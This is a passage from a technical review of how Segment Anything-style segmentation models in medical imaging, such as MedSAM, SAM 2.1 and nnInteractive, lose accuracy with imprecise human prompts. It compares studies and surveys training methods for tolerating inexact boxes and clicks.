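Magg and colleagues first gave computer-made prompts to 11 models. Some of these segment one slice at a time (2D), and others extend the mask from a prompted slice through the whole scan (3D). They then used the students' prompts only with the smallest of the best-performing models in each category, which came from six of the 11 models. These didn't include MedSAM or SAM-Med2D, which had done worse with computer-made prompts. With tight boxes, MedSAM reached a Dice score of 66.9% and SAM-Med2D 78.9%, compared with 90.6% for SAM 2.1 base-plus. MedicoSAM, another medical version of SAM, reached 90.7%, so medical training doesn't always lower the score.

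The table shows how many Dice points the models lost when students' prompts replaced the computer's.

| Dice points lost | Box | Point | Box and point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicoSAM, 2D | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| SAM or SAM 2.1, 2D | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Average of 3D models | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Over all combinations of model and prompt, the average loss was 2.07 percentage points in 2D and 1.06 in 3D, both statistically significant. Scores fell less with point prompts than with box prompts, but they also started lower. With computer-generated prompts in 2D, the best model reached 85.4% with points and 90.7% with boxes.

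3D models already had much lower scores, so their smaller loss doesn't mean they are safer to use. The scores were lower mainly because a mistake on one slice can spread to the next and grow into a neighbouring bone. The number of slices with a prompt mattered far more than the precision of each prompt. nnInteractive, a model designed for 3D scans, reached 76.2% with a tight box on one slice and 90.0% with boxes on all the selected slices. With the same change, SAM 2.1 base-plus fell from 66.1% to 59.8%.

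Some failures were also much more severe than the average loss. For SAM 2.1 base-plus with boxes in 2D, the mean loss was 2.1 points but the standard deviation was 5.8. In one example, a student drew almost the same box on a hip scan twice, and the two 3D masks from SAM 2.1's small version had a Dice overlap of only 64%.

Some errors resembled confusing a shirt with the person wearing it. Bone has a dense outer layer and a spongy interior, which look different on CT. A point or a box doesn't make clear whether the user wants the whole bone or only one of these parts.

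### Tolerating one person's variation

The repeated slices let Magg and colleagues compare a student's first and second prompts for the same object, and the resulting masks. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between the difference in prompts and the agreement of the masks. A strongly negative correlation means that the more the prompts differed, the less the masks agreed.

Every 2D model showed a significant correlation, and so did every 3D model with boxes alone. SAM 2.1's smallest version, given a box and a point in 2D, had one of the strongest correlations, at −0.60. The only two combinations without a significant correlation were nnInteractive with a box and a point (−0.09) and SAM 2.1's smallest version with a single point in 3D (−0.05).

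The team then tested how SAM 2.1 and nnInteractive handled differences between students. It ranked the students by how far their prompts lay from everyone else's, and compared the masks of selected students with those of the other 19. SAM 2.1 was sensitive even with the most typical student, whose points were closest to everyone else's. nnInteractive passed with that student but was clearly sensitive by the sixth in the ranking. No model tolerated all the differences between students.

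A correlation near zero can also mean that a model's masks change a great deal after tiny shifts and no more after large ones. This may have happened with SAM 2.1's smallest version. When a student clicked on the same object twice, the model's two 3D masks had an average Dice overlap of only 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. nnInteractive averaged 88.4% with a box and a point. Magg and colleagues warn against judging sensitivity on its own, and name nnInteractive with both prompts as the best option overall.

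The significance results also don't clearly separate the students. For nnInteractive, a correlation of −0.22 with one student counted as insignificant and −0.27 with another as significant, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Why the two studies look so different

Moskalenko and colleagues report drops of tens of points, compared with one or two in the study by Magg and colleagues. Both studies tested SAM 2.1 base-plus, so its results show where much of the difference comes from.

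| SAM 2.1 base-plus with box prompts | Average loss compared with the tight box |
|---|---|
| Worst plausible box, breast ultrasound | 33.5 IoU points |
| Crowd workers' boxes, breast ultrasound | 9.8 IoU points |
| Students' boxes, bones and implants on CT | 2.1 Dice points, or about 3.4 IoU points |

Most of the difference comes from comparing a worst case with an average. On ultrasound images, the loss falls from 33.5 points to 9.8 when boxes from ordinary users replace those found by the search, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because the search used 503 images and the users 50. The choice between Dice and IoU matters much less, since a loss of 2.1 Dice points near a Dice score of 90% corresponds to roughly 3.4 IoU points.

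That leaves a difference between 9.8 and 3.4 IoU points, which has several possible causes. The students had training, could zoom in, and were told to draw the tightest box. The crowd workers had to cover the target with a rectangle from memory, and half of them used a phone.

The images also differed, since bone is bright on CT and usually has a clear edge, while a lesion on ultrasound often fades into the tissue around it. But tissue type can't explain all the results, because crowd workers' boxes lowered the general models' scores more on heart scans than on ultrasound, although Moskalenko and colleagues describe the targets in the heart scans as simple and similar. Bone can also be hard to segment. In *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs*, SAM and SAM 2 did worse on vertebrae that filled less of their tight box, because the rest of the box contained background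 or parts of other vertebrae.

A fair comparison would give both groups of people the same images, models, instructions and devices. It would include some scans with sharp edges and some with blurred ones, and report IoU and Dice for every object. Researchers could then compare each object's average mask, the worst mask from any participant and the worst mask from a search. Magg and colleagues already have prompts from 20 students for each object, so they could find the worst of the 20 masks without a search. The test could also include RoBox-SAM and PP-SAM, two medical models trained on deliberately imprecise boxes.

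### Separating disagreement from sensitivity

Two doctors may draw different boxes because they disagree about where the organ ends, or because neither can place a corner exactly where they intend. Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, proposed a way to measure these two effects separately.

Let B be the box that a user intends to draw, Δ the small slip made while drawing it, and S(I, B) the mask that the model returns for image I. If the slips are small, the total variance of the mask is approximately

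E_B[Var_Δ S(I, B + Δ)] + Var_B[S(I, B)]

The left expression is the local sensitivity, or how much the mask varies when a user draws the intended box imprecisely. The right expression is the ambiguity, or how much the mask varies because users intend different boxes. More careful drawing reduces only the local sensitivity, while reducing the ambiguity requires users to agree on the organ's boundary.

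The team estimated the ambiguity with a network that predicts a range of plausible boxes for an image. The more widely these boxes spread, the higher the ambiguity score. To measure local sensitivity, they shifted and resized a box by increasing amounts and recorded the smallest change that altered the mask by an average of 0.1. They call this the stability margin. They trained a second network to predict this margin, so that new images wouldn't need the repeated tests.

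MobileSAM and MedSAM were tested on MRI scans of the uterus from 81 women with endometriosis and of the bladder from 94 women with cervical cancer. For MobileSAM, higher ambiguity went with lower Dice scores (correlations of −0.45 for the bladder and −0.30 for the uterus). Larger stability margins went with higher Dice scores (0.36 and 0.44). The two measures were almost uncorrelated, which suggests they capture different problems. Hospital software could use both to warn about an unreliable mask, since neither requires the correct mask once the networks have been trained.

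However, no users took part in the study. The first network learned from a single box per image, which the team calculated from a manual outline. The spread of its predictions may therefore reflect how hard the organ is for the network to locate, rather than how much doctors would disagree.

Some of the numbers are also doubtful. For MedSAM on the uterus, the average stability margin is 0.0001, but the smallest change the team tested was 0.005, so the second network extrapolated this value. For MobileSAM on the bladder, Germani and colleagues report a mean Dice score of 0.29 for images with high ambiguity and high sensitivity, and 0.73 for images low in both. The overall mean is 0.81. If the four groups of images are about the same size, the other two would need to average 1.11, but a Dice score cannot exceed 1.

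Comparing the students' repeated boxes separates the two effects more directly. The median IoU was 93.0% between two boxes by the same student and 90.1% between boxes by different students. The typical mismatch between one student's two boxes was therefore about 70% as large as the mismatch between different students' boxes. On bones, most of the variation seems to come from imprecise drawing rather than disagreement about the target. The balance could be quite different for a tumour with blurred edges.

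### MedSAM fails with clicks

MedSAM is stable with boxes but not with clicks. In *Seeing Through the Tool*, Ho, Le and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 636 colonoscopy images of polyps, with and without surgical instruments pasted over them. They generated the prompts by computer, making each box slightly larger than the tight box around the polyp and placing each click at random in the polyp's inner part.

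On the unaltered images, MedSAM's average Dice score was 74.3% with a box and 2.1% with a click. With a click, SAM 3 reached 82.2% and MedSAM3, its medical version, reached 84.3%. MedSAM's developers retrained it only with boxes, so it never learned to use a click on a medical image. Magg and colleagues list MedSAM as supporting only boxes and didn't test it with points.

MedSAM fails on almost every click, so an unlucky click doesn't explain the failure. If a program still lets users prompt MedSAM with clicks, they may blame their own clicks for the bad masks.

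For the other six models, Ho and colleagues found that, on average, boxes gave better masks than clicks. *MedPixel* (2026) reports the opposite for its own model, with Dice scores of 79.7% for points and 72.4% for boxes. But it used different samples for the two kinds of prompt, so the difference could come from the images.

Boxes are also hard to draw accurately when an instrument hides part of a polyp. In their test with pasted instruments, Ho and colleagues drew each box around the whole polyp, including the hidden part. A doctor can't see that part and would have to guess where the polyp ends. With the largest instruments, MedSAM's score on the visible part of the polyp fell by 49% to 60%, depending on the dataset.

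### Prompts from doctors

No published study seems to report how the masks differ when several radiologists prompt the same model on the same scans. In *nnInteractive* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, one radiologist used the model to outline 12 tumours on MRI and CT scans. The team compared these outlines with those that two radiation oncologists had drawn by hand, and judged the differences against how much the two oncologists' outlines differed from each other. This is a useful test of whether the model's outlines are good enough, but with only one user it can't measure how much results vary between users.

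In *Segment anything model (SAM)‐driven prompt‐guided interactive delineation of gross tumor volume*, physicians drew boxes around rectal tumours on a few slices, and software filled in the boxes between them. Boxes on three slices worked about as well as boxes on every slice, and the choice of the middle slice made no significant difference. The study used a version of SAM retrained on 60 patients' scans and tested it on 40 other patients, so these results may not apply to the original SAM.

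*Interactive deep learning for myocardial scar segmentation using cardiovascular magnetic resonance* compared manual prompts with boxes from an automatic detector. The mean Dice score was 0.60 with automatic boxes, 0.67 with manual boxes, 0.69 with manual points, and 0.74 with manual boxes and points together. Results also varied much more with automatic boxes than with the combined manual prompts (standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.10), so replacing the user with a detector doesn't necessarily make a system more reliable.

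Unlike the crowd workers, doctors also have to decide what to mark. In *Challenges with segmenting intraoperative ultrasound for brain tumours*, three annotators outlined tumours on single ultrasound images, and the researchers compared their outlines with those of a neuroradiologist who had also seen the patients' MRI scans. The outlines agreed only moderately, but agreement improved when the researchers converted them to boxes. The annotators' boxes contained an average of 98% to 99% of the tumour area the neuroradiologist had marked. Boxes may therefore hide some of the disagreement about a tumour's exact edge. But these boxes came from finished outlines, and the researchers didn't give them to a promptable model, so the study doesn't show how much the remaining differences would change a mask.

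## Training models to tolerate imprecise prompts

SAM and MedSAM were both trained on inexact boxes, yet the search still found plausible boxes that lowered their scores. To make such models more tolerant, developers have to improve on the noise already used in training.

### The noise already in SAM and MedSAM

For each training object, Mintun and colleagues gave SAM either a click or a box as its first prompt, with equal probability. The click could land anywhere on the object. For a box, they moved each coordinate of the tight box by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10% of the box's side length and a maximum of 20 pixels. They call this amount of noise a compromise between the tight boxes that programs produce and the loose ones that people may draw. In *Segment Anything in Medical Images*, Ma, He and colleagues (2023) trained MedSAM on boxes randomly perturbed by 0 to 20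 pixels.

So the two models can't have overfitted to exact tight boxes. Moskalenko and colleagues claimed something slightly different, that models overfit to the computer-made boxes used in training, which could still be true. If no edge moves by more than 20 pixels, SAM's training boxes for an object of 400 by 400 pixels had a distance X of at most about 0.19 from the tight box. The median for real users' boxes is about 0.18, so nearly half of them would lie outside SAM's training range. For an object of 100 by 100 pixels, the same limit allows an X of about 0.5, which covers more than 90% of users' boxes.

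Random noise also samples only a tiny fraction of the boxes it could produce. If each edge can move up to 20 pixels either way, an object has about 2.8 million possible boxes. SAM's training went through its images about twice and started with a box half the time, so it used roughly one noisy box per object at most. SAM had to learn to handle the other boxes from its training on other objects. This may be why a box one pixel away from a good one can still fail.

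MedSAM trained for 150 passes over its data. If each pass added new noise to the boxes, it trained on far more boxes per object, which might help explain why it had the smallest gap on breast ultrasound. But it had also trained on ultrasound images, so the noise may not be the reason.

### Training on larger or better-scaled errors

Rahman, Munir and colleagues retrained SAM to outline polyps in colonoscopy images (*PP-SAM*, 2024). During training, they moved each side of the tight box around each polyp outwards by a random 0 to 50 pixels, on 1024-by-1024-pixel images. They then tested the model with boxes enlarged equally on every side, by up to 100 pixels.

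Retraining on a single image raised the Dice score by 20% for box prompts enlarged by 50 pixels and by 37% for those enlarged by 100. With 50 training images, the gain at 100 pixels was 60%. On three polyp collections from other hospitals, the gain was 43.5% to 50%.

These gains are relative to the original SAM, so they include the benefit of training on polyps. To isolate the effect of the noise, Rahman and colleagues also retrained SAM without it, and that version did worse with greatly enlarged boxes. But every box in their tests contained the whole polyp, so the results don't show what happens when a user draws a box that leaves out part of it.

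The right amount of noise also depends on the target's size. For a structure 40 pixels across, a 20-pixel margin on each side gives a box with four times the area of a tight one. Li, Yuan and Tan (2025), in *Optimization of MedSAM model based on bounding box adaptive perturbation algorithm*, argue that training with such boxes teaches MedSAM to include neighbouring tissue when the target is small. They instead scaled the noise to the target and moved the box edges inwards as well as outwards.

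| Change to the training noise | Error rate on small structures | Dice with shrunken boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 73.4% |
| Scaled to the target | 6% | 74.4% |
| Inwards as well as outwards | 16% | 87.4% |
| Both | 2% | 90.7% |

Scaling the noise mostly fixed the errors on small structures, and moving edges inwards mostly fixed the errors with shrunken boxes. The study used only 50 abdominal and 24 lung CT scans, with only a tenth of them for testing. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that no clear line separates reasonable errors from unreasonable ones, which makes the benefit hard to measure.

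### Correcting the prompt first

RoBox-SAM, also from 2024, is designed to correct a poor box before segmenting the object. One module estimates where the target is and predicts offsets that move the box towards it, and can do this several times. A second module automatically adds clicks to support the corrected box. The evaluation used 99,299 medical images covering 25 organs and other targets.

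The correcting network must find the target from a bad box, which is a large part of the segmentation task. If the network locates a neighbouring organ instead, it could make a usable box worse.

Later methods developed the idea further. *Medical Segment Anything Model (MedSAM)*, a review of MedSAM's variants, describes one that refines boxes and points in a loop. Movahedisefat, Fateh and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation*, start from a single click, which MedSAM handles badly, and turn it into a box:

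1. Take the 5 by 5 cells around the click from the grid that MedSAM's image encoder produces.
2. Feed them to a small network that predicts the box's width and height and how far its centre lies from the click.
3. Give MedSAM the predicted box, with or without the original click.

During training, each click is placed at random within a square around the target's centre. The square's area is 30% of the average target's. If a click misses the target, it is moved to a random point inside it. Movahedisefat and colleagues chose 30% as a compromise, because less noise could improve accuracy with ideal clicks but would make the model less tolerant of off-centre ones. The full method reached Dice scores of 0.88 to 0.98 on four medical datasets.

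### Predicting a range of prompts

In some systems, the user supplies one picture with the object marked instead of clicking or drawing on each picture. A network then produces prompts that tell SAM to find similar objects in other pictures. In *ProSAM*, Wang, Sebastian and colleagues (2025) found that such a network often chooses prompts that barely work, so a tiny change to the prompt ruins the mask. This happens because training rewards a good mask regardless of how close the prompt is to failing.

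ProSAM predicts a distribution for each prompt instead of a single value. In training, it draws ten samples from the distribution and minimises their average loss. Once trained, it uses only the distribution's mean, μ. For small random noise ε with variance σ² in each direction, the average loss is approximately

E[L(μ + ε)] ≈ L(μ) + (σ²/2)·ΔL(μ)

where ΔL(μ) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives. It is large when the loss rises steeply around μ, so training favours prompts whose neighbours also work.

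ProSAM, which builds on VRP-SAM, scored slightly higher than it on ordinary tests. Mean IoU rose from 53.3% to 54.6% on COCO-20i and from 71.1% to 72.0% on PASCAL-5i, two sets of everyday photographs. When Wang and colleagues (2025) added strong random noise to the prompts, VRP-SAM's score fell by about 40% and ProSAM's by about 20%.

However, the noise affected the lists of numbers that SAM receives, not the position of a click or box, so the test doesn't measure how well ProSAM's approach handles human errors. The formula also assumes that the loss changes smoothly, but it doesn't at the edge of a one-pixel hole in a box map.

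### Moving the click to a better place

Yang, Thorley and colleagues (2026), in *Promptable segmentation with region exploration enables minimal-effort expert-level prostate cancer delineation*, treat the user's click as a starting point that software can move. Their system outlines tumours on MRI scans:

1. Starting at the click, add neighbouring points if the brightness varies little around them and a separate network is confident about how to classify them.
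2. Show the scan and the resulting mask to a second network, the policy, which picks a new starting point.
3. Discard the old mask and grow a new one from there.
4. Stop when the mask no longer changes or the system reaches a maximum number of steps.

The policy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for improving the mask and a bonus for exploring areas where the other network was uncertain.

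Yang and colleagues tested clicks inside the tumour and clicks up to 20 pixels (10 millimetres) outside it.

| Dice on the PROMIS scans | Click inside the tumour | Click outside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate system | 0.526 | 0.473 |
| SAM 3 | 0.312 | 0.234 |
| MedSAM3 | 0.323 | 0.226 |
| SAM | 0.236 | 0.162 |

A click outside the tumour lowered the prostate system's score by 10% and SAM 3's by 25%. The prostate system tolerates bad clicks partly because it doesn't depend much on the click. A version that received no click still scored 0.456, which was only 0.07 lower than with a good click and hardly lower than with a misplaced one.

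### When training includes only one kind of prompt

Tolerance for errors in one kind of prompt doesn't carry over to another. GleSAM, a 2025 version of SAM for poor-quality images, was trained only with positive clicks. In *PGE-SAM*, Nguyen, Mai and Le (2026) tested GleSAM on heavily degraded photographs from LVIS, adding corrective clicks over several rounds. Its IoU was 28.2% when the test began with three clicks and 13.5% when it began with a box.

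Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to GleSAM's training, though they didn't test this by retraining it with boxes. GleSAM also did badly with clicks compared with the original SAM, which scored 62.2% in the same test. GleSAM wasn't trained for several rounds of correction, which may have lowered both of its scores.

MedSAM, trained only with boxes, has the opposite weakness. On medical images, its average Dice score was 78.6% with boxes alone but 51.5% in a test that mixed boxes and clicks. PGE-SAM trained on both kinds of prompt, with boxes that could be too large or too small. On the degraded LVIS photographs, it scored 73.7% when starting with three clicks and 73.3% when starting with a random choice of clicks or a box.

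### Tests that resemble the training

Most of these methods faced test errors much like those in their training, all of them made by a computer.

| Method | Prompts in training | Prompts in the robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| PP-SAM | Boxes with each side moved outwards at random | Boxes enlarged equally on all sides |
| MedSAM with scaled noise | Boxes enlarged or shrunk at random | Boxes enlarged or shrunk by computer |
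| ProSAM | Random samples around each predicted prompt | Predicted prompts with random noise added |
| Prostate system | Random clicks inside the tumour | Random clicks inside or just outside the tumour |
| PGE-SAM | Random clicks and inexact boxes | The same mixture, plus clicks only and boxes only |

*SAM^Med* (2023), an earlier medical system, trained and tested its model on randomly shifted boxes to imitate real users. The prostate test is somewhat harder than most because the model's training included no clicks outside the tumour. PP-SAM's test also went beyond its training, with margins up to twice as large as those used in training.

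None of these robustness tests used prompts from real people or searched for the worst plausible prompt. Random noise isn't a close substitute for either, and Moskalenko and colleagues judged random boxes like RoBox-SAM's less realistic than their own.

Two of the projects involved people, but only to measure how long annotation took. Two radiologists outlined adrenal tumours about 82% faster with MedSAM. They marked each tumour's long and short axes, software calculated the boxes from those marks, and the radiologists then corrected the masks by hand. Ma and colleagues didn't report how the masks varied with the radiologists' marks. In the prostate study, choosing a click took 131 seconds per patient, compared with 1,093 seconds for a full outline. Yang and colleagues leave tests with several users to future work.

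None of the methods in the table used the worst plausible prompts or user-drawn boxes for training. Quesada and colleagues came closest by retraining SAM's prompt encoder on human clicks from PointPrompt.

Training on random noise and training on the worst prompts have different goals. With L for the loss, M for the correct mask and P for the set of plausible prompts:

random noise: minimise the average of L(f(x, p), M) over random p

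worst prompts: minimise the maximum of L(f(x, p), M) over all p in P

Suppose one box in a thousand gives a loss of 0.9 and the others give 0.1. Fixing the bad box lowers the maximum loss from 0.9 to 0.1 but lowers the average by only 0.0008, so training on random noise does little to fix it.

Training SAM on the worst prompts might be computationally feasible. Mintun and colleagues report that the mask decoder needs less than 1% of the image encoder's computation. A 50-step search for one object would therefore add less than half the computation the encoder uses, though searching for many objects in each image would add much more.

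The boxes from 2,500 people could also make random noise more realistic. The boxes cover only 500 objects, too few to train a general model directly, but developers could measure how they differ from the tight box around each object and apply similar errors to other objects.

### Tolerance can take away control

A user may also draw a small box on purpose. Suppose a person in a photograph is 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall with a hat, but 180 pixels tall without it. A tight box that leaves out the hat is at a distance X of about 0.10 from the box that includes it, which is close to the most common distance for real users' boxes. A model that treats every difference of this size as a mistake will include the hat even when the user deliberately left it out.

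Training can't remove this conflict if the model returns only one mask. Suppose a prompt is a plausible request for either of two objects, one inside the other, and the smaller covers a fraction r of the larger one's area. Any mask the model returns will have an IoU of at most √r with at least one of them. If a shirt covers 36% of a person, for example, no mask can have an IoU above 60% with both the shirt and the person. A developer who widens the range of tolerated prompts until some prompts fit both objects has to accept this limit or favour one object.

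In medicine, the purpose of a prompt can be to specify whether the user wants a part or the whole. Ma and colleagues describe one clinician who wants a liver tumour and another who wants the whole liver. Li and colleagues note that users often narrow a box to make their intention clearer when a shape is complicated. Yet they train their model on shrunken boxes paired with the mask of the full target, which could teach it to ignore the narrowing.

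Tests with one target per image can't detect this loss of control. If a picture contains a single polyp, a model could ignore the box, outline the polyp and get a perfect score for tolerance. A better test would include prompts for both an object and one of its parts, and check that the model still tells them apart.

Nobody can express a choice by moving a box's edge one pixel, so removing the small holes in the box maps would make a model more reliable without taking any control from the user. For larger differences, a program can show several masks, as SAM can for a single click, or let the user remove an unwanted part, such as a hat, with a negative click.
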